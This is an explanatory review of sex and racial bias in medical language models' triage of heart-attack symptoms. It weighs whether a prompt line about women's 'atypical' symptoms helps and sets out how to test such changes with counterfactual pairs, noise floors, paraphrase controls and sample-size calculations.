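### Older attempts to correct bias in medical models

In *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management*, Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 how to treat patients with ACS, changing only the patient's sex or race and repeating each question 200 times. For unstable angina, the model recommended coronary angiography or a stress test in 60.5% of answers about women and 95.5% of answers about men. For both types of heart attack, it recommended one of these tests in every answer.

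As a remedy, the researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning before it answered, an instruction that named no group. Across all three earlier conditions, the model had recommended the tests for 88.3% of women and 99.2% of men. With the new prompt, it recommended them for 89.2% of women and 88.8% of men. The gap closed, but almost entirely because the model recommended the tests less often for men and suggested consulting a specialist instead.

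Attempts to correct one bias can also make another worse. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 difficult clinical cases, balanced by sex and ethnicity. They tested it on cases written in several versions, including one that gave no sex and one that gave no ethnicity. The gap in accuracy between the women's and men's versions narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points, but the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy widened from 6.0 to 7.9 points. Accuracy on cases about Black patients fell from 2.5 points above the version with no ethnicity to 2.4 points below it.

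The improvement on sex was also smaller than it looks. Before fine-tuning, the model did slightly better on cases that stated the patient's sex than on those that left it out. Afterwards, it did worse on the cases that stated it, by 2.5 points for women and 3.5 for men. These differences are all small, and some could be due to chance.

Benkirane and colleagues found this trade-off with fine-tuning, not with debiasing prompts, which had inconsistent effects. With GPT-4 Turbo, an instruction about fairness lowered accuracy by almost four points for both sexes. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy compared with the plain question was 1.7 points higher for men and 0.5 points lower for women.

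### The argument that naming groups corrects bias

The case for naming women in the prompt rests on the claim that models serve women with heart disease worse without guidance in the prompt. That is true of ChatGPT 3.5, of DeepSeek-V3.1 in EQUITRIAGE and, on a few hospital notes, of the GPT-4o model Krieger and colleagues tested. But most of the EQUITRIAGE models and the pain audit showed no clear skew against women. If a model does not make this error, an instruction that names women has no such error to correct.

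The developer also has to assume that the error comes from overlooking how women's heart attacks present, which the examples don't support well. DeepSeek's gap was widest for chest pain, the textbook symptom. ChatGPT 3.5's gap appeared in cases that already described ACS, when the question was which tests to order. The cases already included the important information, and both models still recommended less for the woman. A sentence about nausea and back pain would not have added anything useful.

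An attend instruction fits these errors better, since it can warn that doctors under-investigate women. Nobody seems to have tried one on such cases.

Supporters of naming groups can argue that vague appeals to fairness do worse, since Wang and colleagues observed that these can make a model deny real differences. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which medical models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities than models that took it into account. These are good arguments against telling a model to ignore groups, but not for telling it to attend to them, which in Wang's experiments led models to draw distinctions where none existed.

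More capable models may solve only part of this problem. In the same experiments, they were better at limiting distinctions to the cases that called for them, but no better at recognising real differences.

Another argument for the line is that people benefit from learning about group differences. *Biology, Bias, or Both?*, a review of sex and gender in heart disease, recommends teaching the public and clinicians how heart attack symptoms differ between women and men. A woman who has heard only about chest pain can learn from this, but the claim already appears many times in a language model's training data. Even for people, the evidence is limited. The review mentions a search that found only 13 published studies of interventions to reduce the gap between women's and men's heart outcomes.

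Naming a group makes more sense when the group is the audience. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a study in which researchers had GPT translate questions and answers about kidney transplants into Spanish and tailor them to the Hispanic community. GPT's translations scored higher for accuracy than human ones, but this comparison can't show how much the tailoring helped.

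In the translation task, the group determines how to phrase the text, whereas in triage it is evidence about what is wrong with one patient. A difference of about five percentage points in chest pain rates is weak evidence. A chatbot could reasonably use a woman's sex to choose its examples and explanations but not to decide how urgently she needs help.

### The argument that naming groups writes in stereotypes

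Critics of such sentences point out that a prompt about groups makes a model write about groups, which Mardian and Liu showed in all 47 of their models. A developer can fairly answer that an instruction to account for disparities invites remarks about them, and that most of the remarks were correct and harmless. The extra text becomes a problem only if the model exaggerates a difference between groups or applies it to the wrong person.

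Psychology gives a reason to expect exaggeration. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which studies political stereotypes, draws on the idea that people judge a trait to be representative of a group when it is more frequent there than in a comparison group, even if it is uncommon in both. The measure is the share of the group with the trait divided by the share of the comparison group with it.

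In the largest meta-analysis of ACS symptoms, 39% of women and 28% of men had nausea or vomiting, a ratio of 1.39. The ratio is 1.24 for having no chest pain (26% against 21%) and 0.94 for chest pain (74% against 79%). Judged by these ratios, nausea is more representative of a woman's heart attack than chest pain is, although almost twice as many women have chest pain. Psychologists say that a stereotype formed this way has a kernel of truth, meaning that it exaggerates a real difference. People who think this way wrote much of the text that language models learn from, so the models may have picked up the exaggeration.

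Some models seem to exaggerate group differences in medicine. When GPT-4o invented heart attack patients, nearly all of them were men. In Wong's headache experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the youngest woman the diagnosis that is more common in women. Wong suggests that requiring a single reply with no follow-up questions may have made this worse, because the patient's sex was the most informative detail the model had.

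Neither experiment had a sentence about women in the prompt. The developer can correctly argue that the stereotype is already in the model's weights and that leaving the sentence out won't remove it. But if a model already overstates how different women are, telling it again that they are different is unlikely to help.

The last step in the critics' argument, that exaggeration causes harm, has the least evidence. A chatbot with the developer's line might tell a woman with crushing chest pain that her symptoms are unusual for a woman. It might also give less weight to a man's nausea and back pain because it associates them with women. No study has measured how often either happens. The closest available estimate for an instruction to attend to groups is the 0.8-point fall in accuracy, which comes from exam questions and from sentences that mostly prompted remarks about race and income.

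Critics can therefore show that these sentences change what models write, but not that the changes harm patients. Defenders can't show that a sentence about women has led to an earlier diagnosis for any woman. The critics have the better case against this line, because it appears in every conversation and its author hasn't shown that the model makes the error the line is meant to fix.

### False claims, overweighted claims and disputed words

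A claim instruction can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | "Women having a heart attack rarely have chest pain." | Delete it |
| The claim is true but gets too much weight | "Heart attacks are more common in men than in women." | Keep it out of the decision about urgency |
| The claim is true but its wording is disputed | "Women's heart attack symptoms are often atypical." | Describe the symptoms instead |

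Developers can't rely on the model to catch a false claim. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study, found that language models tend to comply with illogical requests for medical information and produce false statements, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the error. The researchers expect models to find subtler mistakes even harder to resist. A false sentence about women in a system prompt would be a subtle mistake, because it sounds like a textbook.

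A model can also produce false claims about groups by itself. In the audit by Khan and Paasche-Orlow, Docus AI's report for the woman mentioned atypical symptoms in women, while its report for the man included the claim that ACS can present with jaw and back pain "especially in males", which conflicts with the research on symptoms. Docus also described immediate care as "crucial" for the man, but prompt evaluation as "important" for the woman.

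Ada Health, another product in the audit, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a true claim has been given too much weight. For the same symptoms without chest pain, it put the probability of a heart attack at 6 in 100 for the man and 3 in 100 for the woman, and added only for the woman that heart attacks are slightly more common in men. Her odds are about 48% of his, which is within the range found in studies of emergency patients and callers, so the estimate may be reasonable.

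The list of results is more worrying. Hyperventilation came first for both the man and the woman, but heart attack came third for him and fifth for her. Ada noted beside the woman's first result that hyperventilation affects women more often than men. Someone who reads only the top of her report sees a relatively harmless explanation that seems to fit her sex. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the threshold for urgent care should depend on a patient's absolute risk, not on how it compares with somebody else's.

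Disputed wording is the easiest problem to fix. Cardeillac and colleagues accept that women's symptoms differ on average but want to drop the terms "typical" and "atypical", so a developer can describe the difference without them. Most cardiologists might accept this version: "Women having a heart attack are somewhat more likely than men to have nausea, breathlessness or back pain, usually together with chest pain."

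Even with better wording, the sentence isn't useful for triage, because in the Edinburgh study these symptoms barely distinguished women with an MI from other women. The phrase "usually together with chest pain" is accurate, but it could make a model less concerned about the woman in the example, who hasn't mentioned chest pain.

The developer's original line, "Women often present with atypical heart attack symptoms", can have any of the three problems, depending on how the model reads "atypical". If it means symptoms other than chest pain, the sentence is true of many women and nearly as many men. If it means no chest pain at all, "often" refers to about a quarter of women with ACS, and the model may take it to mean most of them. If it means that the symptoms probably don't come from the heart, the sentence contradicts itself.

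### No direct test, and a line about symptoms instead

No published study appears to have tested a claim instruction about women's heart attack symptoms by giving a model the same cases with and without it. Mardian and Liu tested equity sentences on general medical questions. Khan and Vaidean asked GPT-4 for facts about women rather than supplying them. The Docus result comes closest, but Khan and Paasche-Orlow could not see the product's internal instructions, so the sentence about women could have come from a developer's prompt or from the model's training.

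Without such a test, the developer can avoid most of the dispute by writing about symptoms instead of women:

> Acute coronary syndrome, including a heart attack, can occur without chest pain in any patient, so do not rule it out because chest pain is absent. If a patient suddenly develops breathlessness, unusual tiredness, or discomfort in the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen or jaw, with no other clear cause, advise them to call an ambulance. Nausea or sweating together with any of these is a further reason for concern.

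This wording is untested. Its list of symptoms follows the 2021 American chest pain guideline, which counts them as equivalent to chest pain. Under it, the woman in the example gets the advice the developer wanted, and so does a man with the same three symptoms. It doesn't use the word "atypical" or make any claim about how women differ from men, so it gives a model no difference to exaggerate.

The new line omits the fact that heart attacks without chest pain are more common in older people and in people with diabetes. A developer would have a better reason to add that than a sentence about sex, but it would be another claim instruction, with the same risk that the model gives it too much weight. A model given the phrase "especially in older patients" might respond with less urgency to a 52-year-old.

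A symptom-based line could also cause too many false alarms. Mardian and Liu expect that any instruction with strong associations will make models bring up related content, whether or not it applies. A sentence about silent heart attacks might lead the chatbot to mention them to everyone with a sore back. If 1,000 users report one of the listed symptoms without chest pain and ten of them have ACS, sending all 1,000 to hospital would result in 990 unnecessary trips. The words "suddenly" and "no clear other cause" should reduce that number, but they could also lead the model to miss some of the ten, for example by accepting a patient's theory that the back pain came from gardening. The clinic, not the model, should decide how many unnecessary trips are acceptable.

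The line also would not correct a model that rates the same complaint as less urgent when it comes from a woman, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did with chest pain. At best, it would raise the urgency for both sexes and leave the gap unchanged. Hiding the patient's sex from the step that decides urgency, or switching to another model, would be a better remedy.

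## How medical AI outputs should be validated

A developer who replaces the line about women in a prompt with one about symptoms, or who hides the patient's sex, still has to check that the change helps. There are four main ways to do this, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each test can show

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
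| Flip rate | Counterfactual pairs | How often answers change with the patient's sex | Which sex loses out, or which answer is right |
| Direction of flips | Counterfactual pairs | Which sex gets the less urgent answer more often | Which answer is right |
| Agreement with clinicians | Cases with a clinician's decision | Whether the model decides as clinicians do | Whether the clinicians were right |
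| Accuracy against a confirmed diagnosis | Cases with test results and follow-up | How many MIs the model misses and how many false alarms it raises | Whether the patient's sex caused the errors |

Accuracy against a confirmed diagnosis matters most to patients, but a model can catch equal shares of women's and men's heart attacks and still treat women worse. Suppose the women with heart attacks in a hospital's records are older than the men and arrive with worse vital signs, which makes their cases easier to recognise. The model catches 80% of heart attacks in both groups, but it would have caught 90% of the women's if their records had said "man". A counterfactual test, which changes only the patient's recorded sex, would reveal this. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women less urgent than otherwise identical men, although its ratings matched hospital admissions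 about equally well for both sexes (a calibration gap of 0.013).

Some kinds of equality are also incompatible. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that, when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect predictor can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates across the groups. In the Edinburgh figures, about 12% of women and 16% of men had a type 1 MI. Suppose that, for both sexes, a model catches 80% of MIs and one in five of the patients it flags has an MI. Among 1,000 women, it catches 96 of 120 MIs and flags 480 people, so 384 of the 880 women without an MI (44%) get a false alarm. Among 1,000 men, it catches 128 of 160 MIs and flags 640 people, so 512 of the 840 men without an MI (61%) get one. Before looking at the results, a tester has to decide which equality matters. For a chatbot that advises people whether to call an ambulance, equal shares of missed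 MIs seem more important than equal shares of false alarms.

Scoring a model by its agreement with clinicians can reward it for copying their bias. Suppose 100 women need an ECG at once, and the triage nurses give 80 of them the right urgency level and 20 a lower one. A model that copies every decision would agree with the nurses 100% of the time, while one that rates all 100 women correctly would agree 80% of the time. A hospital choosing by agreement would pick the worse model. Checking outputs against published guidelines doesn't fully solve this. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, warn that treatment rules come from the same care system as the disparities, so a model that undertreats every group alike can stay within the accepted range.

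A confirmed diagnosis is a better standard, but hospital records of MIs, like the symptom studies, leave out patients whom doctors sent home untested. Records are more complete at hospitals that order troponin tests freely and check whether the patients they discharge return with an MI.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

A flip rate means little without a noise floor, which is how often decisions change between runs of the same prompt. To measure this, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote 16 fictional cases and had an AI agent take each patient from triage to referral, making six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. They ran every case ten times with identical prompts and compared the runs in pairs. For their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of the paired decisions differed. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution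 with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

Setting the randomness to zero removed the noise in three of the four small models that the researchers ran on their own computer. At that setting, a model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five answers removed 39% of Claude Haiku's noise.

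An early pilot shows how easily noise can pass for bias. With four cases and one run each, 6 of 24 decisions changed when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Rerunning the original description unchanged altered 5 of 24. (The researchers later found that they had reworded one prompt in the reference runs, so even the five are unreliable.)

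Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate doesn't give the size of the bias, either. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the relationship for yes-or-no decisions. If a model sends the man to hospital with probability *m* and the woman with probability *w*, then:

- the noise floor is 2*m*(1 − *m*) for the man's version and 2*w*(1 − *w*) for the woman's;
- the expected flip rate is *m*(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *m*), which equals the average of the two floors plus (*m* − *w*)².

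Suppose the model sends the man to hospital in 70% of runs and the woman in 60%. Two independent runs of the same prompt would disagree 42% of the time for the man and 48% for the woman, which are the noise floors. The flip rate, or how often the man's and woman's versions get different answers, would be 46%, only one point above the average floor. A tester who measured only the woman's floor would find a flip rate below it and might conclude that the patient's sex doesn't affect the model's answers, although the model sends the woman to hospital ten points less often.

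The direction of the flips shows the bias more clearly. In the same example, the model sends only the man in 28 of every 100 pairs and only the woman in 18. McNemar's test checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. With 100 pairs, this split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but with 1,000 pairs, a split of 280 to 180 could not. The test needs only one run per version, though it can miss biases that favour women in some cases and men in others.

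### Comparing a change of sex with a change of wording

A flip rate well above the noise floor may still have little to do with sex, because any edit changes a prompt's wording as well as its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and kept the sex the same, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference could be chance, although with 919 questions the sex swap could plausibly have caused up to about four percentage points more flips than the paraphrase.

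Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases that other researchers had used to argue that sex and writing style sway language models more than they sway doctors. Two Llama 3.1 models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The researchers swapped the patient's sex, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain or made the language more colourful. For every edit, they also wrote a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. This matching matters because larger edits change more answers. Paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the smaller model's answers about managing at home, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

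Only 5 of the 120 comparisons with the matched paraphrases were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Swapping or removing the patient's sex had no detectable effect beyond that of rewording. Comparing the edits only with reruns of the same prompt would have given a different impression, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the noise between reruns. However, 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

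The method can detect an effect when there is one. When Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the sex changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. They also gave two Qwen models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman multiplied the larger model's odds of "professor" by about 0.6. That would lower an even chance to 38%, but few biographies started near even odds, so answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

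The medical results give developers little reassurance. A model that changes one answer in seven after a light rewording is unreliable for everybody. Even if rewording a case and swapping the patient's sex change answers equally often, the model may still be biased, because rewording might change answers in random directions while the swap changes them mostly to women's disadvantage. Rewording can also slightly change a case's meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, which makes a real effect of sex harder to detect. And 100 cases are too few to rule out a small effect.

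### How the answer format changes a triage result

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the case included a remark that could sway the judgement of urgency. The chatbot had to choose one letter, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency room now, even if it would normally have asked a question first. It chose a less urgent level than the doctors' reference answer in 51.6% of emergencies.

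That figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, and 33 of those answers were wrong. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. The chatbot correctly sent all 128 patients with a stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency room. It didn't undertriage any heart cases, but none of those cases was a heart attack. The closest was new chest pain on exertion, for which the reference answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

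The remark that could sway the chatbot affected borderline cases, in which the doctors accepted either of two triage levels. The chatbot's answer shifted in 13.3% of those cases when the message contained the remark and in 3.3% when it didn't. Just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. This is good evidence that a short addition to a prompt can change triage, and that testing only clear-cut cases won't reveal this.

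Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. In their first experiment, with an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Two Claude models chose the emergency room every time in both formats.

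In an early version of their article, they concluded that natural conversation corrects models' triage errors. They withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which six models answered the original 60 cases in four formats. The table shows how often the answers fell within the range the doctors accepted, and how often the models undertriaged the four cases that produced the 51.6% figure.

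| Question | Answer | Within accepted range, all 60 cases | Undertriaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style text | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original text without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Changing only the answer format moved the undertriage rate from 17% to 50%. In the free-text answers, every case of undertriage was advice that the scorers placed at "within 24 to 48 hours", though it usually told the patient to get care the same day. For the patient with ketoacidosis but no laboratory results, the models typically wrote that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones at once and go to hospital if the values were high or they couldn't check. The scorers were GPT-5.4 and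 Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested. They had to turn this advice into a single letter, and they often chose C, the 24-to-48-hour option.

The exam-style format produced the least undertriage of the four formats, so these results don't support the claim that it caused the undertriage. In the case of asthma with test results, the six models given the exam-style prompt sent the patient to the emergency room in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level in 13 of 16. This difference points to the product itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so they can't rule out that it performs worse than the models they used.

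Their stronger argument is that the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. The figure comes from two medical conditions, and a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient without test results clearly needed an emergency room. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee had suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, and Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had not tested other prompts. They argued that real messages are messier than their cases, so real performance is unlikely to be better. OpenAI said that the study didn't reflect typical use, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse.

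The test result for the woman with nausea, breathlessness and upper back pain could depend on the scoring rule. A chatbot might tell her, "See a doctor today, and call an ambulance if you develop chest pain." A tester should count this answer as a miss. If she is having a heart attack, she needs an ambulance now, and the developer wants to prevent her from waiting for chest pain that may never come. Another scorer might count the answer as urgent advice, so the tester should write the rule down before reading any answers.

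Testing single answers also misses how the conversation continues. About 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro's second experiment made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a way to test the rest of the conversation using a simulated patient who replies over several turns. Researchers used it on three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, and found that the chatbots recognised emergencies but then backed down as the conversation went on. Women in the VIRGO study were more likely than men to have attributed their symptoms to stress, so a test for this chatbot should include a simulated patient who says her symptoms are probably just stress.

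### Testing one added sentence, step by step

A developer could test the line "Women often present with atypical heart attack symptoms" as follows.

1. Choose the outcome and the scoring rule. Here the outcome is whether the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance now. The clinic also sets the number of extra false alarms it will accept for each additional MI caught.

2. Collect cases from patients whose final diagnosis is known, both with and without an MI. The cases should include women and men of various ages and enough MIs without chest pain. Make a second copy of each case that changes only the patient's sex, leaving out cases where that makes no medical sense. If the copies contain names, use several per group and the same random seed for both copies, as Young and Matthews advise in their pain audit.

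3. Write several versions of the system prompt. One has no added sentence and another has the developer's sentence. A third has a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Patients often travel to clinics by public transport." A fourth could mention heart attacks but not women: "Heart attacks often present with several different symptoms." If the third version changes the answers as much as the developer's does, any extra sentence would have had that effect. If the fourth does, the topic matters and the reference to women adds nothing.

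4. Run every case under every version several times, each in a new conversation and in random order, so that a change in the service during the test doesn't affect one version more than another. Use the same model, settings and answer format that patients will get.

5. Calculate the noise floor separately for each version of the prompt, because a new sentence can also make a model less consistent.

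6. Count missed MIs and false alarms separately for women and men. Then compare the versions case by case, and use the copies with the sex changed to see which way the flips go.

7. Read a sample of the replies from each version. Look for details the patient never gave, such as race or income, and for the words "typical" and "atypical". Check too whether the chatbot tells any woman with chest pain that her symptoms are unusual, or tells a man that his are more common in women.

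8. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the service changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that companies update hosted models without changing their names, so the clinic should also rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule.

A hypothetical example shows why the sixth step has to separate results by sex. Suppose the clinic has 100 women and 100 men with MIs, and 900 women and 900 men without.

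| Added sentence | Women's MIs missed | Men's MIs missed | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 180 | 190 |
| Neutral | 19 | 17 | 185 | 188 |
| Developer's | 14 | 21 | 270 | 185 |

With the sentence, the model catches six more MIs in women, but it misses five more in men and raises 90 more false alarms among women. An overall score would barely change, because the total number of missed MIs falls only from 36 to 35. The developer would have good reason to look for a different sentence, perhaps one about symptoms, and to test it against a neutral text of the same length.

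An instruction that doesn't mention any demographic group can also change triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon a patient must be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest figure in their article, though they ran each case only once. A similar instruction would be another sensible candidate for the chatbot.

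### How many heart attacks a test needs

In van Oosterhout's meta-analysis, 74% of women and 79% of men with ACS had chest pain. A model that recognised MIs only by chest pain would therefore catch about 74% of MIs in women and 79% in men, so a useful test should be able to detect a five-percentage-point gap.

The number of confirmed MIs needed in each sex is:

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

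The 1.960 sets the false-positive risk at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. With 0.74 and 0.79, the bracket is 0.1924 + 0.1659 = 0.3583. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,125 MIs in women and 1,125 in men. If 12% of the women and 16% of the men tested have an MI, as in Edinburgh, a hospital would need records for about 9,400 women and 7,000 men.

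With 50 MIs of each sex, the test would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the five-point gap. An 80% chance would require a gap of about 25 points, such as 79% against 54%. Repeating each case ten times doesn't fix this, because it improves the estimates for the same patients without adding new ones. A referee made the same point about Ramaswamy's 960 answers, which came from 60 cases.

Counterfactual pairs need fewer cases because the two versions differ only in the patient's sex. If the output flips in 15% of pairs and the net difference between the sexes is five points, about 460 pairs are enough to detect it. Fifty pairs would be too few because they would produce only seven or eight flips. The result would be significant under McNemar's test only if every flip went against the same sex, since a split of seven to one gives p = 0.07.

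A null result from 50 vignettes is weak evidence that a model treats women and men alike, unless the researchers show that it rules out differences large enough to matter. For example, in Ramaswamy's study, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 19 of 112 women and 16 of 112 men among cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner. The odds ratio, adjusted for the case, was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53. The data are therefore compatible with women having anywhere from about half to more than seven times men's odds of undertriage.

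Even a small set of well-chosen cases, say fifty, can reveal a large failure, such as a model that never recommends hospital care for patients without chest pain. It can also help a developer discard bad prompt wordings before paying for a larger test.

### Reporting standards and regulators

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist of 19 main items for researchers who publish medical studies of language models. According to EQUATOR Network's *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, it covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a model. The details researchers should report include the model's name, version and last training date. Under the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets, people who compile data should be open about its limitations, and users should check how those limitations affect different groups.

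Standards like these cover what researchers disclose, so researchers can meet them without testing whether their results depend on the prompt. When the referee asked about other prompts, Ramaswamy and colleagues cited TRIPOD-LLM and reported that they had used one template and tried no alternatives. That met the standard for openness, but readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on the template until Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied it.

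The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original one.

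In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, which doesn't bind manufacturers, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices report performance by subgroup, including by sex. A general chatbot may fall outside the FDA's rules if its maker says it isn't for diagnosis, although Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people still use such products for triage.

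Under either system, it is hard to dismiss a prompt edit as too small to matter if it changes which patients the software sends to hospital. A clinic that wants to keep adjusting its prompt could include the test above in its plan for future changes, along with the number of missed MIs in women and in men at which it would withdraw an edit.
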